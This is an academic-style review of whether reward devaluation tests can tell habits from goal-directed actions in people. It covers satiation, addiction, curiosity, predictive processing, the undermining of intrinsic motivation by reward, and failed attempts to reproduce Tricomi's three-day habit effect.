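Hommel's popcorn example cites *Working for food you don't desire* (2014), by Watson, Wiers, Hommel and de Wit, in which participants learned to press keys for popcorn and chocolate. After they had eaten their fill of one food, they pressed its key less. Hommel's later account of the logic of satiation mentions only popcorn, so it omits the comparison with chocolate, which answers much of his objection.

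The experiment gave a different result in a further test, which used cues that participants had learned to associate with popcorn or chocolate. When a cue appeared, they pressed more for the food it signalled, even if they had just eaten their fill of it. *Alcohol devaluation has dissociable effects on distinct components of alcohol behaviour* reports a similar pattern. Devaluing alcohol made people choose it less often overall, but an alcohol cue still made them choose it more.

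Shared motives cannot explain the effect of a cue, because they favour neither key. A lasting fondness for popcorn can't explain it alone either, since it would be the same without the cue. The effect looks stimulus-driven, but participants may also have taken the cue as a sign that the food was available, which would give them a reason to press. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, mentions this explanation for the effects of drug cues.

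Using two outcomes helps less if only one response is useful at a time. In one widely used task, each image on the screen goes with one correct key and one food, and researchers compare how fast people press for the two foods on different trials. On any given trial, the alternative to pressing is doing nothing. The shared motives no longer cancel out, because only pressing serves them. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants in this task may press out of boredom. They may also think that collecting more rewards counts as doing well, or want to save the food for later, and they know that nobody will make them eat it during the test.

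### Checking that desire has fallen

Experimenters can also ask participants how much they still like each food. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, 14 people rated the food they had eaten to satiety as less pleasant than the alternatives, and it was the only food they chose less often. Ratings can also reveal problems. In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, average hunger ratings fell from 60 to 12 after the meal but had risen to 22 by the start of the test. The food that participants had not eaten also became less pleasant, though by a smaller amount, so satiation had partly devalued the food that was supposed to keep its value.

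An average can also conceal people whose liking barely changed. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed data from two earlier food experiments and compared each person's ratings with their key presses. People whose liking for the devalued food fell more, relative to the other food, also shifted their pressing more (rank correlations of 0.20 and 0.28). Changes in hunger did not correlate significantly with pressing in either experiment. This fits the popcorn illustration, in which a meal removes the hunger but leaves most of the reasons for eating. However, differences in liking account for only a little of the variation in pressing. The true link could be stronger if the ratings were imprecise, but the data do not show that leftover liking explains most of the failures.

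Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also ran an experiment that left participants less reason to want the devalued outcome. The 107 participants pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money. Before the test, a message warned that one of the two would now reduce their earnings, so they had no sensible reason to save it up for later. A statistical analysis identified a group of 71 people who clearly shifted away from the devalued outcome, and most of the remaining 36 also shifted somewhat. In the earlier food experiments, most people had not adjusted their pressing.

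The comparison is informative but confounded, because the new experiment changed both the kind of reward and the way it lost value. Participants who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as less unpleasant, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the warning. A participant who mistakenly believed that gold was still valuable would have a reason to keep pressing, even with no other motive.

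Even in a good two-response design, motives specific to the devalued outcome remain a problem. A person may still want popcorn for its crunch, which chocolate lacks, and a smoker may still choose a cigarette over a sweet because smoking confirms his self-image. Ratings can capture such motives only if people rate how much they want the outcome overall, not just how hungry they are or how it tastes. If a person's overall desire for popcorn has fallen relative to chocolate but her choices between them do not change at all, several motives no longer explain her behaviour.

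Hommel anticipates the complaint that someone could always invent another goal to explain away an apparent habit. He replies that his theory makes testable predictions. For example, it would count against the theory if people said "red" on seeing the word RED when they had no task involving reading or colour. But that result would test his general theory of action, not why a particular person kept eating. To test that, researchers would have to name the remaining motive in advance and remove it too, for instance by having her eat alone. If she then stopped, the motive would explain why she had failed the first test. If she kept eating after the researchers had removed every motive they could name, habit would be the better explanation.

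Because one action can serve several motives, the fact that an action continues after its reward is devalued is weaker evidence that it is a habit. The argument does not show that every such action has a goal, and even a thoroughly unreliable test would not settle whether habits and goal-directed actions are different kinds.

### Addiction and acting against one's interests

People with addictions keep taking drugs despite serious harm, so their drug use seems to no longer serve a purpose. According to the habit account, repeated drug rewards have turned drug seeking into a habit triggered by drug-related stimuli. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* describes addiction as an extreme form of such a habit.

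Hommel and Wiers point out that drug use "despite adverse consequences" often meets both the belief criterion and the desire criterion. A person who takes a drug to get high is right about its effect and probably enjoys it. Some people with addictions say the drug has lost its value for them. They may no longer expect much pleasure but still want relief from withdrawal or distress, which is also an outcome.

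Hogarth builds a theory of addiction on such motives. He argues that people with addictions choose drugs because they expect them to be very rewarding, and that bad moods, pain and withdrawal raise this expected value until it temporarily outweighs the goal of abstaining. In one experiment he reviews, smokers learned two responses, one earning points for tobacco and the other points for food. They then smoked until they wanted no more. The experimenters put some of them in a good mood and others in a bad one, then tested their choices without delivering rewards. Satiation reduced tobacco choice in the good-mood group, but participants whose mood had worsened chose tobacco more often than before.

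An experimenter who knew only that these smokers were sated might have concluded that they were acting from habit. The two-response design would not have prevented this mistake, because tobacco relieves a bad mood for many smokers and food may not. The smokers had probably often smoked when upset, so a learned link between bad moods and smoking could explain why they would do so again. It explains less well why they favoured a laboratory response that they had learned before the experimenters changed their mood, because they had to connect that response with tobacco. Still, the mood may have brought tobacco to mind and primed the response, as a food cue can, without the smokers working out how much better a cigarette would make them feel.

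The best evidence for the habit account comes from four studies in which animals learned one response for a drug and another for food, in separate sessions. Devaluation reduced the responses for food but not for the drug. Hogarth doubts that this explains human addiction, because drug seeking generally remains sensitive to devaluation when rats can choose between two levers, and people outside the laboratory usually have alternatives. The animals in the four studies also became sensitive to devaluation as soon as the response delivered the devalued drug again. People who seek drugs usually get them, so such a habit should not last long once the drug has lost its value.

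Hogarth counts 11 devaluation tests in people across seven papers. Eight found no sign that drug users, or the more dependent among them, were less sensitive to devaluation. In the other three, the participants who responded less to devaluation also knew less about how the task worked, so they may have lacked the relevant belief rather than acted out of habit. *Intact corticostriatal control of goal-directed action in Alcohol Use Disorder* likewise found that people with the disorder changed their choices normally when an outcome lost value. However, only three of Hogarth's 11 tests offered a drug as a reward, and the participants in all three were young adult smokers. The others used outcomes such as snacks, drinks and electric shocks. The tests are evidence against a general tendency towards habit in drug users, but weaker evidence about how someone with a severe addiction comes to take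 the drug itself.

Persistence through punishment is also ambiguous. A rat that keeps working for a drug despite electric shocks may be insensitive to the punishment, or it may want the drug more than other rats do. Hogarth lists 15 animal studies that measured both persistence under shock and, separately, how much the animals valued the drug. In 11 of them, the animals that persisted more also valued the drug more. The other four found no such connection.

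Researchers still disagree about the role of habit in addiction. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* doubts that a shift towards habit necessarily produces compulsive drug use, but it also criticises Hogarth for dividing two brain systems too sharply. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replies that the critics stress the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder and neglect the similarities. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025), in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, have since returned to their criticism of how researchers define compulsion.

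Whichever account is right, drug use can be irrational and still have a goal. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit values an evening without cigarettes at 7 and a cigarette at 5. After a quarrel, the relief she expects from smoking adds 4 to the cigarette's value, bringing it to 9, so she smokes. The next morning she regrets it. Smoking conflicted with her goal of quitting, but she did it for an outcome she wanted at the time.

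Hommel and Wiers observe that conflicts of this kind are everywhere, because some goals last seconds and others last years. They see no reason why short-term goals should need a different mechanism from long-term ones. A conflict with social convention, rather than with the person's own goals, has even less bearing on whether the person acted for a goal. Habits can also be sensible, as when a driver fastens her seat belt without thinking about accidents.

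Hommel and Wiers go further and claim that there is no objective justification for calling unhealthy behaviour less rational than healthy behaviour. Their case against the irrationality criterion does not depend on this claim. A smoker who has asked a clinic to help her stop may be right to call her smoking irrational by her own standards and still light each cigarette because she expects and wants relief.

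## Actions done for information or for their own sake

Some actions bring no food, drug or money. Hommel and Wiers base their second argument against reward-based tests on the claim that "even the least motivated action still serves the important goal of testing environmental predictions". For example, a visitor to a friend's house might flip an unlabelled switch to see what it does. Whether a light comes on or nothing happens, she learns something about the house. If she wanted to know, her action had a goal, although an experimenter would find no external reward to devalue.

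Hommel and Wiers draw on Edward Tolman, an American psychologist known for his work on how rats learn mazes. They credit him with the view that acquiring information, and so reducing uncertainty, is rewarding in itself. They describe information-seeking as a drive that is satisfied by less uncertainty, much as hunger is satisfied by food. They cite Daniel Berlyne's 1960 book *Conflict, Arousal and Curiosity* on novelty-seeking and on choice as a way of reducing uncertainty. They also point to several families of theory that explain action without external reward. According to ideomotor theory, for example, people control their actions by anticipating the effects, and according to predictive-coding theories, the brain's main activity is to minimise surprise by making better predictions.

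Information theory offers a way to measure how much an action could teach. If its possible effects have probabilities pᵢ, the agent's uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If the visitor thinks the switch is equally likely to control a lamp or a fan, her uncertainty is 1 bit, and one flip removes it. Her host, who is 99 per cent sure that it controls the lamp, has only 0.08 bits left to gain.

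The host's case is a problem for the argument. The actions that psychologists suspect of being habits are mostly ones that people have performed hundreds of times, and people have the least left to learn from these. A smoker learns almost nothing by lighting her twentieth cigarette of the day. An action can also yield information without being performed for that reason. For example, every step a person takes tests whether the floor will hold, but this is hardly ever why people cross a room.

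Hommel and Wiers apply the same idea to the Stroop task. The word changes from trial to trial, and participants can resolve their uncertainty about it only by processing it. They argue that an information-seeking system should be expected to use the word, since it gives the right answer on half the trials. But how much the word helps depends on the number of colours. If there are two equally common colours, a word that is right half the time carries no information about the answer. If there are four, and errors are spread evenly over the other three, reading the word reduces uncertainty from 2 bits to about 1.8. People may well read for information, but we can't conclude from the 50 per cent figure alone that reading helps them.

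### Surprise at effects that do not matter

Hommel and Wiers draw their experimental evidence from *Action-effect negativity* (Band, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2009), which Hommel co-authored. Participants learned by trial and error which responses were correct, using feedback that was only probabilistically related to their responses. Their responses also produced stimuli irrelevant to the task, some of which followed a given response often and others rarely. The researchers recorded event-related potentials, which are changes in the brain's electrical activity time-locked to an event.

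Negative feedback produced a characteristic negative deflection, as in earlier studies. Rare but irrelevant effects produced a similar but shorter one. People who slowed down more after negative feedback also tended to slow down more after rare effects. Band and colleagues concluded that people use links between actions and effects to anticipate what will happen next, even when they learned those links automatically and the effects are irrelevant.

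Hommel and Wiers describe the reactions to unpredicted effects and to actual errors as the same. This is somewhat stronger than the original finding, which was that unpredicted effects produced a similar but shorter signal. The experiment is good evidence that people predict the effects of their actions without being asked to, so it bears on the belief criterion. It is much weaker evidence about desire, because a person can register an unexpected tone without having pressed the key to learn about tones. Participants were also trying to learn the task, which gave them another reason to respond.

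Later work suggests that what a person is trying to do affects how the brain responds to such surprises. Widmann, in *The Impact of Action Intention Versus Action‐Effect Intention on Auditory Prediction Error*, had two groups produce tone patterns by pressing sequences of buttons. One group followed musical notes, which imply a particular sound, and the other followed letters, which indicate only which button to press. The pairing of presses and tones was the same for both groups. When a tone violated this pairing, an early sensory response appeared only in the group that followed notes, while the N2b, a later response that reflects more cognitive processing, appeared in both.

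The letters group had therefore learned which tone went with which button, but this was not enough to produce the early response. Widmann concludes that people also need something like the goal of producing a particular effect. The requirements for the later response are less clear. *The auditory brain in action*, a review of this research, describes an experiment by Le Bars and colleagues in which the N2b appeared only when participants chose their actions freely, not when a cue specified them. In Widmann's experiment, symbols specified every press, but the N2b still appeared.

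Response speed is a more direct measure of motivation. *Immediate action effects motivate actions based on the stimulus–response relationship* (Tanaka, Watanabe and Tanaka, 2020) starts from a finding by Eitam and colleagues that people respond faster when their actions have an immediate effect than when the effect is delayed. An effect with no evident use can apparently make people act more vigorously. But they speed up before they have learned what each action produces, so the gain is hard to attribute to a desire for a specific, expected outcome. It may be closer to the general drive that makes a hungry rat do everything more vigorously.

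### When payment displaces interest

Hommel and Wiers add that external rewards tend to undermine internal goals and values. They conclude that studies that treat sensitivity to external reward as the mark of intentional action are "particularly undiagnostic". For example, if paying someone to solve puzzles makes her care less about puzzles, studying her while she is paid may reveal little about why she solves them at home.

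Their evidence for the effect is *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards on intrinsic motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999), which combined the results of 128 studies. Intrinsic motivation means readiness to do something for its own sake. Researchers usually measure it by ending the rewarded period, leaving people free to do what they like, and recording how much they return to the task. The effect size d is the rewarded group's average minus the unrewarded group's, divided by the standard deviation, so a negative d means the rewarded group did less.

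Rewards for engaging in the task reduced free-choice activity the most (d = −0.40), followed by rewards for completing it (−0.36) and rewards for performing well (−0.28). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.40 means a randomly chosen unrewarded person would do more of the task than a randomly chosen rewarded one about 61 per cent of the time. The effects on people's reported interest in the task were smaller, at −0.15 for engagement rewards and −0.17 for completion rewards. Positive feedback increased free-choice activity.

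The finding has been controversial since Deci first reported it in 1971. In 1994 Cameron and Pierce published a meta-analysis of the same literature and concluded that the negative effects were limited and easy to prevent in practice. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, answered that the 1994 analysis was seriously flawed and its conclusions wrong. *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues* maintained that the negative effects are not pervasive. Hommel and Wiers therefore base a general claim about external rewards on one side of a long dispute, and even on that side the size of the effect depends on what people have to do for the reward.

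Even if Deci and colleagues are right that payment can reduce interest in a task, devaluation tests don't necessarily mislead. Suppose a puzzle is worth 3 to someone for its interest and another 5 for the money, and reading a magazine is worth 2. If the money becomes worthless, the puzzle is still worth 3, so she carries on, and an experimenter might mistake this for habit. But if payment has reduced her interest from 3 to 1, the puzzle is now worth less than the magazine, so she stops. In this case, the undermining effect makes the test more likely to detect that she was acting for a goal.

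The claim about undermining is at odds with the argument from several motives. If external rewards weaken internal motives, fewer remain to explain why an action persists after devaluation. Hommel and Wiers could hold that some internal motives survive, which is plausible given the modest effect sizes, but then they can't also rely heavily on the claim that rewards displace internal goals.

The fall in free-choice activity is hard to explain as a habit built by reward. A model-free agent that had been rewarded with both interest and money would start the free period with a stored value of 8 for the puzzle, compared with 3 for an unpaid agent. As it worked without pay, its stored value would fall towards 3 but not below it, so it should do at least as much as the unpaid agent. In these studies, the people who had been paid did less than those who had not. Something must have changed how much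 they valued the activity itself, or how they understood it.

The undermining effect does make it risky to generalise from laboratory results. Someone who presses a key for money may pass a devaluation test because money has become her main reason, and we couldn't infer from her result how she acts when no one pays her. The risk is smaller for dull tasks, such as pressing a key for popcorn, because most people have little interest in them for a reward to displace. Rewards can also strengthen a goal while they are on offer. Hommel and Wiers themselves cite evidence that high incentives can reduce or eliminate interference in tasks like the Stroop, and that rewards for good performance seem to increase people's focus on what the task requires.

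### Curiosity as a desire

The visitor who flips a switch to find out what it does wants to find out. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, treat curiosity in just this way. A scientist runs an experiment because she believes that data will follow and she is curious, much as a rat pulls a lever because it expects food and is hungry. (Heyes is the psychologist who proposed the belief and desire criteria with Dickinson.)

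On this view, the argument from information counts against using food or money as the only measure of desire. It does not refute the desire criterion, provided that "reward" includes outcomes that people value for internal reasons. Hommel and Wiers nearly concede this when they call information-seeking a drive and the reduction of uncertainty its reward, since an agent with such a drive wants something.

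They could avoid the concession only by holding that prediction explains action without any desire, as some predictive-processing theorists do. These theorists think the brain can reduce a mismatch between its predictions and the world either by revising the predictions or by acting to make them come true. On this view, a hungry rat presses the lever because it expects to press it, and it expects that because it expects not to be hungry. Yon and colleagues quote proponents who see "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

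Yon and colleagues object that beliefs and desires differ in what ought to change when they fail to match the world. If I believe that my hand is on the mug and it isn't, I should change the belief. If I want my hand to be on the mug and it isn't, I should move my hand. A single state can't play both parts at once, and predictive theories try to get round this by adjusting how much weight, or precision, the brain gives to predictions and to evidence from the senses. In a simple version, the brain's estimate is

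x̂ = wp + (1 − w)e,

where p is the predicted position of the hand, e is the position that the senses report, and w is the weight on the prediction. Let the hand be at 0 cm and the mug at 30 cm. To get the hand moving, the brain predicts that it is already at 30 and sets w high, say at 0.9. Its estimate of where the hand is now comes out at 27 cm, which is badly wrong. Lowering w to 0.1 gives a much better estimate, 3 cm, but then the brain mostly corrects the prediction and has little reason to move.

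Yet people can act and watch what they are doing at the same time. If something disturbs a reach, they correct it mid-movement. Yon and colleagues take this as evidence that beliefs and desires are separate at some level of the brain, though they allow that other levels may not distinguish them. They also mention cases that are hard to describe if expecting and wanting are the same state. Some people with addictions expect little pleasure from a drug but still feel strongly compelled to take it, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things that they believe will have no effect.

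The objection is strongest against theories that have only one kind of prediction. Yon and colleagues point out that newer models separate predictions about the world from predictions about what the agent might do, and that theorists could use this distinction to bring back something like beliefs and desires. Doing so would mean giving up part of the promise to explain everything with one principle.

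Curiosity is another problem for the purely predictive view. Someone who wanted only to avoid surprise could sit in a dark, silent room, where almost nothing unexpected would happen. The visitor who tries the switch makes a surprise more likely. A theorist might answer that people expect themselves to explore, but an expectation that makes someone get up and try the switches functions as a desire.

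### Making information worthless

Widening "reward" to include internal value saves the desire criterion, but someone can then suggest a motive for any action, so researchers can't use the criterion to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. Hommel and Wiers accept that their own theory is similarly broad. It counts an action as goal-directed if it satisfies some criterion that the agent holds, which they say arguably applies to all human behaviour studied so far.

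As with the leftover reasons for eating popcorn, the remedy is to name the motive in advance and remove it. This is possible when the motive is information, because an experimenter can give the subject the information so that there is no need to act to get it.

In a hypothetical experiment, the experimenter deals two hidden playing cards, A and B, on every round, each equally likely to be any of the four suits. A participant may press either the left key, which shows her card A, or the right key, which shows her card B. She then guesses both suits and earns 8 points for each correct guess. If she hasn't seen a card, she has a one-in-four chance of guessing its suit, worth 2 points on average. Seeing the card makes her guess certain to be correct, so it gains her 6 points on average and removes 2 bits of uncertainty. She practises until she presses both keys about equally often.

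Before the test round, the experimenter takes the participant away from the keys and either tells her the suit of card A or cancels the guess about it so that nothing depends on knowing the suit. When she returns, pressing either key shows only a blank screen, as in an extinction test. Other participants get the same treatment for card B, so a general liking for one key can't explain the result.

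| Change before the test | Points gained by looking at A | Uncertainty removed by looking at A | Participant who wants only points | Participant who wants only to know | Participant with a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 bits | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Guess about A cancelled | 0 | 2 bits | Prefers B | No preference | No preference |
| Suit of A given away | 0 | 0 bits | Prefers B | Prefers B | No preference |

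Cancelling the guess separates people who want information so they can use it from people who are simply curious. Revealing the suit in advance removes both motives. A participant who still presses the two keys equally often is not choosing between them for the information. Motives such as pleasing the experimenter apply to both keys, so they do not favour either one.

Practice with the keys couldn't have taught her to make the switch, because in training she could never press a key for a card she already knew. To avoid the left key on the first choice, she has to connect what the key shows with the fact that she no longer needs to see it. The first choice matters most, since after one blank screen she may start pressing to find out what has gone wrong. Researchers would therefore need many participants rather than many presses from each. They should also ask participants to rate how sure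 they are of the suit, since someone who suspects the experimenter of lying still has something to find out. These ratings would serve the same purpose as ratings of liking in experiments with food.

Cancelling the guess does not change the card or the key, but a participant who wants only points no longer has any use for seeing the card, because its value to her came from her goal. The value of money and food can also depend on goals. For example, a person collecting coins for a display has no use for a second copy of one she already owns. An experimenter who treats the value of a reward as fixed may therefore misjudge what a participant wants. Changing a participant's goal can devalue an outcome as effectively as a large meal devalues food.

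## Experiments that looked for reward-insensitive habits in people

Adams found that after long training, rats kept pressing a lever for food that had lost its value. If people form habits in the same way, the longer they practise an action, the less devaluing its reward should affect it. This pattern appeared in an experiment published in 2009, but most later attempts to reproduce it have failed. Psychologists disagree about whether the participants in those attempts never formed habits or formed them almost at once.

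### Three days of practice

In a 2009 experiment by Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, participants saw abstract patterns on a screen. Each pattern signalled that pressing a particular key could earn one of two snacks, M&Ms or Fritos (corn chips). A snack became available every 10 seconds on average. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three. They then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them, before an extinction test with the same keys. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had eaten, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

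De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the same effect in five experiments. In the first two, participants pressed foot pedals to avoid an electric shock to one wrist or a loud noise in one ear. The experimenters then disconnected an electrode or removed an earphone, so there was nothing left to avoid on that side. In the third, participants earned coins marked with symbols until a "stock market crash", after which some coins made them lose points. The last two, in New York and Amsterdam, followed Tricomi's procedure closely, but participants sat in an ordinary testing room instead of lying in a brain scanner.

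The table gives each experiment's Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A value of 4 means that the results are four times as probable if the length of training makes no difference to the effect of devaluation as if it does. A value below 1 favours the hypothesis that it does.

| What participants worked for | Participants | Training compared | Bayes factor for no effect of training |
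|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoiding a noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal, in the same people | 4.04 |
| Snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 or 3 days | 3.96 |
| Snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 or 3 days | 3.71 |

In all five experiments, participants responded less for the devalued outcome. The failure to find habits was least clear in the noise experiment, where the overall effect of training narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062) and the group with 48 trials per signal differed from the group with 4, as the habit account predicts. But the group with 96 trials did not differ from the group with 4, which is odd if habits grow with practice. Small samples are not an obvious explanation for the failures, because de Wit and colleagues calculated that 16 people would give them an 80 per cent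 chance of detecting an effect as large as Tricomi's, and all their experiments had far more participants.

The long-trained participants in the two snack experiments had plenty of practice, pressing the keys about 8,600 and 11,400 times on average, compared with roughly 1,900 and 2,100 times in the one-day groups. In Amsterdam, the three-day group agreed more strongly than the one-day group that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", although the groups did not differ significantly on the questionnaire as a whole. Practice may therefore have made pressing feel more automatic without making it less sensitive to the value of the snack.

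De Wit and colleagues also mention that a forgotten instruction, rather than a habit, could have produced Tricomi's result. On the first day of the original experiment, the experimenters told participants that they didn't have to keep pressing if they no longer wanted a snack. The one-day group heard this on the day of the test, but the three-day group had heard it two days earlier and may have forgotten it. In New York and Amsterdam, participants heard it every day. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this difference is minor.

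Four laboratories, in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv, then repeated the snack experiment together and registered their main analysis in advance. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 306 people in five samples. Participants completed either two training sessions in one day or twelve over three days. Devaluation affected responding in every sample, but its effect did not differ significantly with the amount of training in any of them (p between 0.24 and 0.66). When Pool and colleagues combined their data with those from the earlier snack experiments, the effect of devaluation was 0.54 standard deviations after one day and 0.41 after three. The difference is in the direction the habit account predicts, but it is small and not significant (p = 0.23).

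The scanner is unlikely to explain why Tricomi's result differed. In one of the Pasadena samples, participants lay on their backs, kept still and listened to recorded scanner noise, but training had no significant effect. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report that Gera and colleagues later repeated the experiment in a real scanner and obtained almost the same results as Pool's group.

Three days of training may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. The laboratory participants also learned two actions for two outcomes, and rats trained in that way tend to stay sensitive to devaluation however long they practise. Training in daily life may work better. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* presents a method for inducing habits through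 a mobile app. The laboratory failures therefore show that a few days of key-pressing do not reliably make people insensitive to reward, but they do not rule out that people can become so.

### Habits after a single day

In unplanned analyses, Pool and colleagues found that their participants fell into two clusters. The 94 people in one cluster shifted clearly away from the devalued snack, while the 212 in the other changed their pressing little or not at all. The second cluster included 68 per cent of those who had trained for one day and 71 per cent of those who had trained for three. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task may create habits so quickly that most people had one after the first day, so further training could change little.

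They also explored whether stress mattered, using questionnaires from 199 participants. Among people who reported little anxiety, worry and similar feelings, longer training was associated with less sensitivity to devaluation. There was no such association among people who reported a lot of these feelings, apparently because they were already insensitive after one day. Anxious people are less likely to volunteer for scanner studies, so Tricomi's participants may have been calmer than average, which would explain why training affected them. But the link with anxiety is exploratory and correlational, and the sites did not all use the same anxiety questionnaire. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 105 people and did not find it, although their participants worked for money instead of food.

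Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also doubt that the larger cluster had formed habits. Even if one day were enough to create a habit, they argue, three days should create a stronger one, and a good test should detect the difference. They linked weak devaluation to continued pressing in two food experiments, one by Pool's group and one by Gera's, so at least some of the people who seemed habitual may still have wanted the snack. In their own experiment with money, 55 people trained for one day and 52 for three, and the extra training again had no effect.

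A second test in Amsterdam also suggests that many people who keep pressing could easily stop. After participants had still pressed for the devalued snack in the extinction test, De Wit and colleagues had them name the snack they still wanted and told them to respond only for that one. Each pattern now appeared for 0.8 seconds. Over 27 appearances of each pattern, participants pressed 22.5 times on average for the snack they wanted and 2.6 times for the other, and the length of training again made no difference. A strong habit should have caused more mistakes under this time pressure. The instruction may have helped participants suppress a weak habit, but perhaps they had kept pressing earlier because pressing carried no penalty and nobody had given them a reason to stop.

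### Inferring a habit from a missing effect

A habit can keep responding from dropping after devaluation, but so can inattention, forgetting or a meal that left the person wanting more. How much a missing effect tells us depends on how common these other causes are. By Bayes' rule,

P(habit | no drop) = P(no drop | habit) P(habit) / P(no drop).

Suppose half of all participants act from habit, and 90 per cent of them show no drop in responding. Suppose 40 per cent of the others also show no drop, because they have misunderstood the task or still want the food. The probability that someone who shows no drop acts from habit is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or about 69 per cent. If better procedures reduced the 40 per cent to 5 per cent, the probability would rise to about 95 per cent.

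De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Kicking the habit*, set two conditions that a test must meet before insensitivity counts as evidence of habit. It must be sensitive enough to detect an effect of the outcome if there is one. It must also target the outcomes that might control the behaviour, since removing one motive may leave another, such as wanting to answer correctly. They compare these conditions with ones that psychologists apply to claims of unconscious learning. If an experimenter asks about the wrong piece of knowledge, a participant may appear to have learned nothing consciously even though she noticed something else useful.

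De Houwer and colleagues ran three experiments modelled on earlier studies by de Wit's group, which had classified some behaviour as habitual. They changed the tests to target outcomes that the original tests had not targeted, and each time they found that participants knew about outcomes that could have controlled the behaviour. The original devaluation test had therefore not met the second condition. This undermines the earlier conclusion, because the behaviour may have been goal-directed, but the experiments do not establish that it was, since people can know about an outcome without acting for it.

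Forgetting is a risk when training lasts for days. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 29 people trained on six days to respond to pictures of coloured buildings, each of which led to a picture of either a face or a landscape. Their average score on questions about which building led to which outcome fell from 93 per cent in the first session to 79 per cent just before the devaluation test. The experimenters corrected the mistakes before the test, but people who had remembered less still tended to distinguish less between valued and devalued outcomes. This link was significant only after the exclusion of two participants who had done the opposite of what the instructions said. Such a failure to distinguish may reflect a missing belief, as Perez and Dickinson suggest of rats on interval schedules.

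Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2022) add, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, that many animal studies are so small that they can easily miss a real effect. If devaluation changes responding by half a standard deviation, an experiment that compares two responses in each of 12 rats will fail to detect the change about two times in three. A researcher who treats every non-significant result as a habit will therefore misclassify many animals that are sensitive to devaluation.

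The extinction test adds to the problem because responding fades once an action stops producing a reward. A rat might press 20 times for a valued food and 10 times for a devalued one in the first minute, 6 and 5 times in the second, and twice for each in the third. It would look goal-directed at first and habitual by the end. Watson and colleagues recommend showing how responding for each outcome changes over the test, and calculating sensitivity at different stages with a correction for how much each animal presses overall. They also warn that the test can miss a real habit, because people or animals that notice it differs from training may start attending to outcomes again.

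### Model-free learning and failed tests

Even a genuine failure to respond to devaluation may reflect either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. Researchers have tried to separate the two by measuring model-free and model-based learning in the same people.

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, used a task in which people make choices in two steps. Each first choice usually leads to one second stage but occasionally to another, where a second choice may earn a reward. Suppose someone makes a first choice, reaches the less likely stage and earns a reward. A model-free learner will tend to repeat that first choice because a reward followed it. A planner will tend to switch to the other first choice because it leads more often to the stage where the reward was earned.

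Models of this task often combine the two kinds of value in a single equation,

Q = ωQ_MB + (1 − ω)Q_MF,

where Q_MB is the planned value, Q_MF is the stored value and ω is the weight on planning. With this equation alone, anyone who plans more must rely less on stored values. To find out whether model-free learning itself goes with insensitivity to devaluation, researchers have to estimate the strength of each kind of learning separately.

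Gillan and colleagues found that people who relied more on planning adjusted their behavior more when an outcome lost value, but their reliance on model-free learning did not predict their response. De Wit and colleagues report that a second study had the same result. A third study, which used a task similar to the one with coins, found a moderate link with planning and none with model-free learning.

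The app study, by contrast, found in an exploratory analysis that model-free learning was related to how people responded to devaluation (F(1,119) = 8.66, p = 0.004). The researchers had expected this relation to depend on how long people had trained, but it did not.

The other studies may have found no link between model-free learning and sensitivity to devaluation because the task measures model-free learning imprecisely. But estimates of planning from the same choices did predict sensitivity to devaluation, so the task can't have been too noisy to show any relationship. On balance, a failed devaluation test is better evidence of poor planning than of heavy reliance on stored values. De Wit and colleagues also cite evidence that failures in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were associated with poor knowledge of which response earned which outcome, but not with how well patients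 knew which response went with each stimulus.

A proposal by Miller and colleagues would explain why the link is missing. It holds that model-free and model-based learning both contribute to goal-directed control, while habits come from repetition alone, as Zhang and colleagues also believe. Watson and colleagues discuss the proposal and note that it lacks direct experimental support.

### Looking for the practised response

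Watson and colleagues want researchers to measure features of habits themselves, instead of only showing that goal-directed control is absent. Habits are usually defined as fast, automatic and triggered by a situation. But speed and self-reported automaticity vary by degree, with no clear point at which an action becomes a habit. A more direct method is to make a practised response wrong and see whether people still produce it.

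*Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four stimuli. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and another for about 40 trials. Both groups then learned a revised rule that swapped the correct keys for two of the stimuli. In the test, participants had to respond exactly on the last of four evenly spaced tones. The stimulus appeared at an unpredictable moment before that tone, which let the experimenters control how long participants had to prepare.

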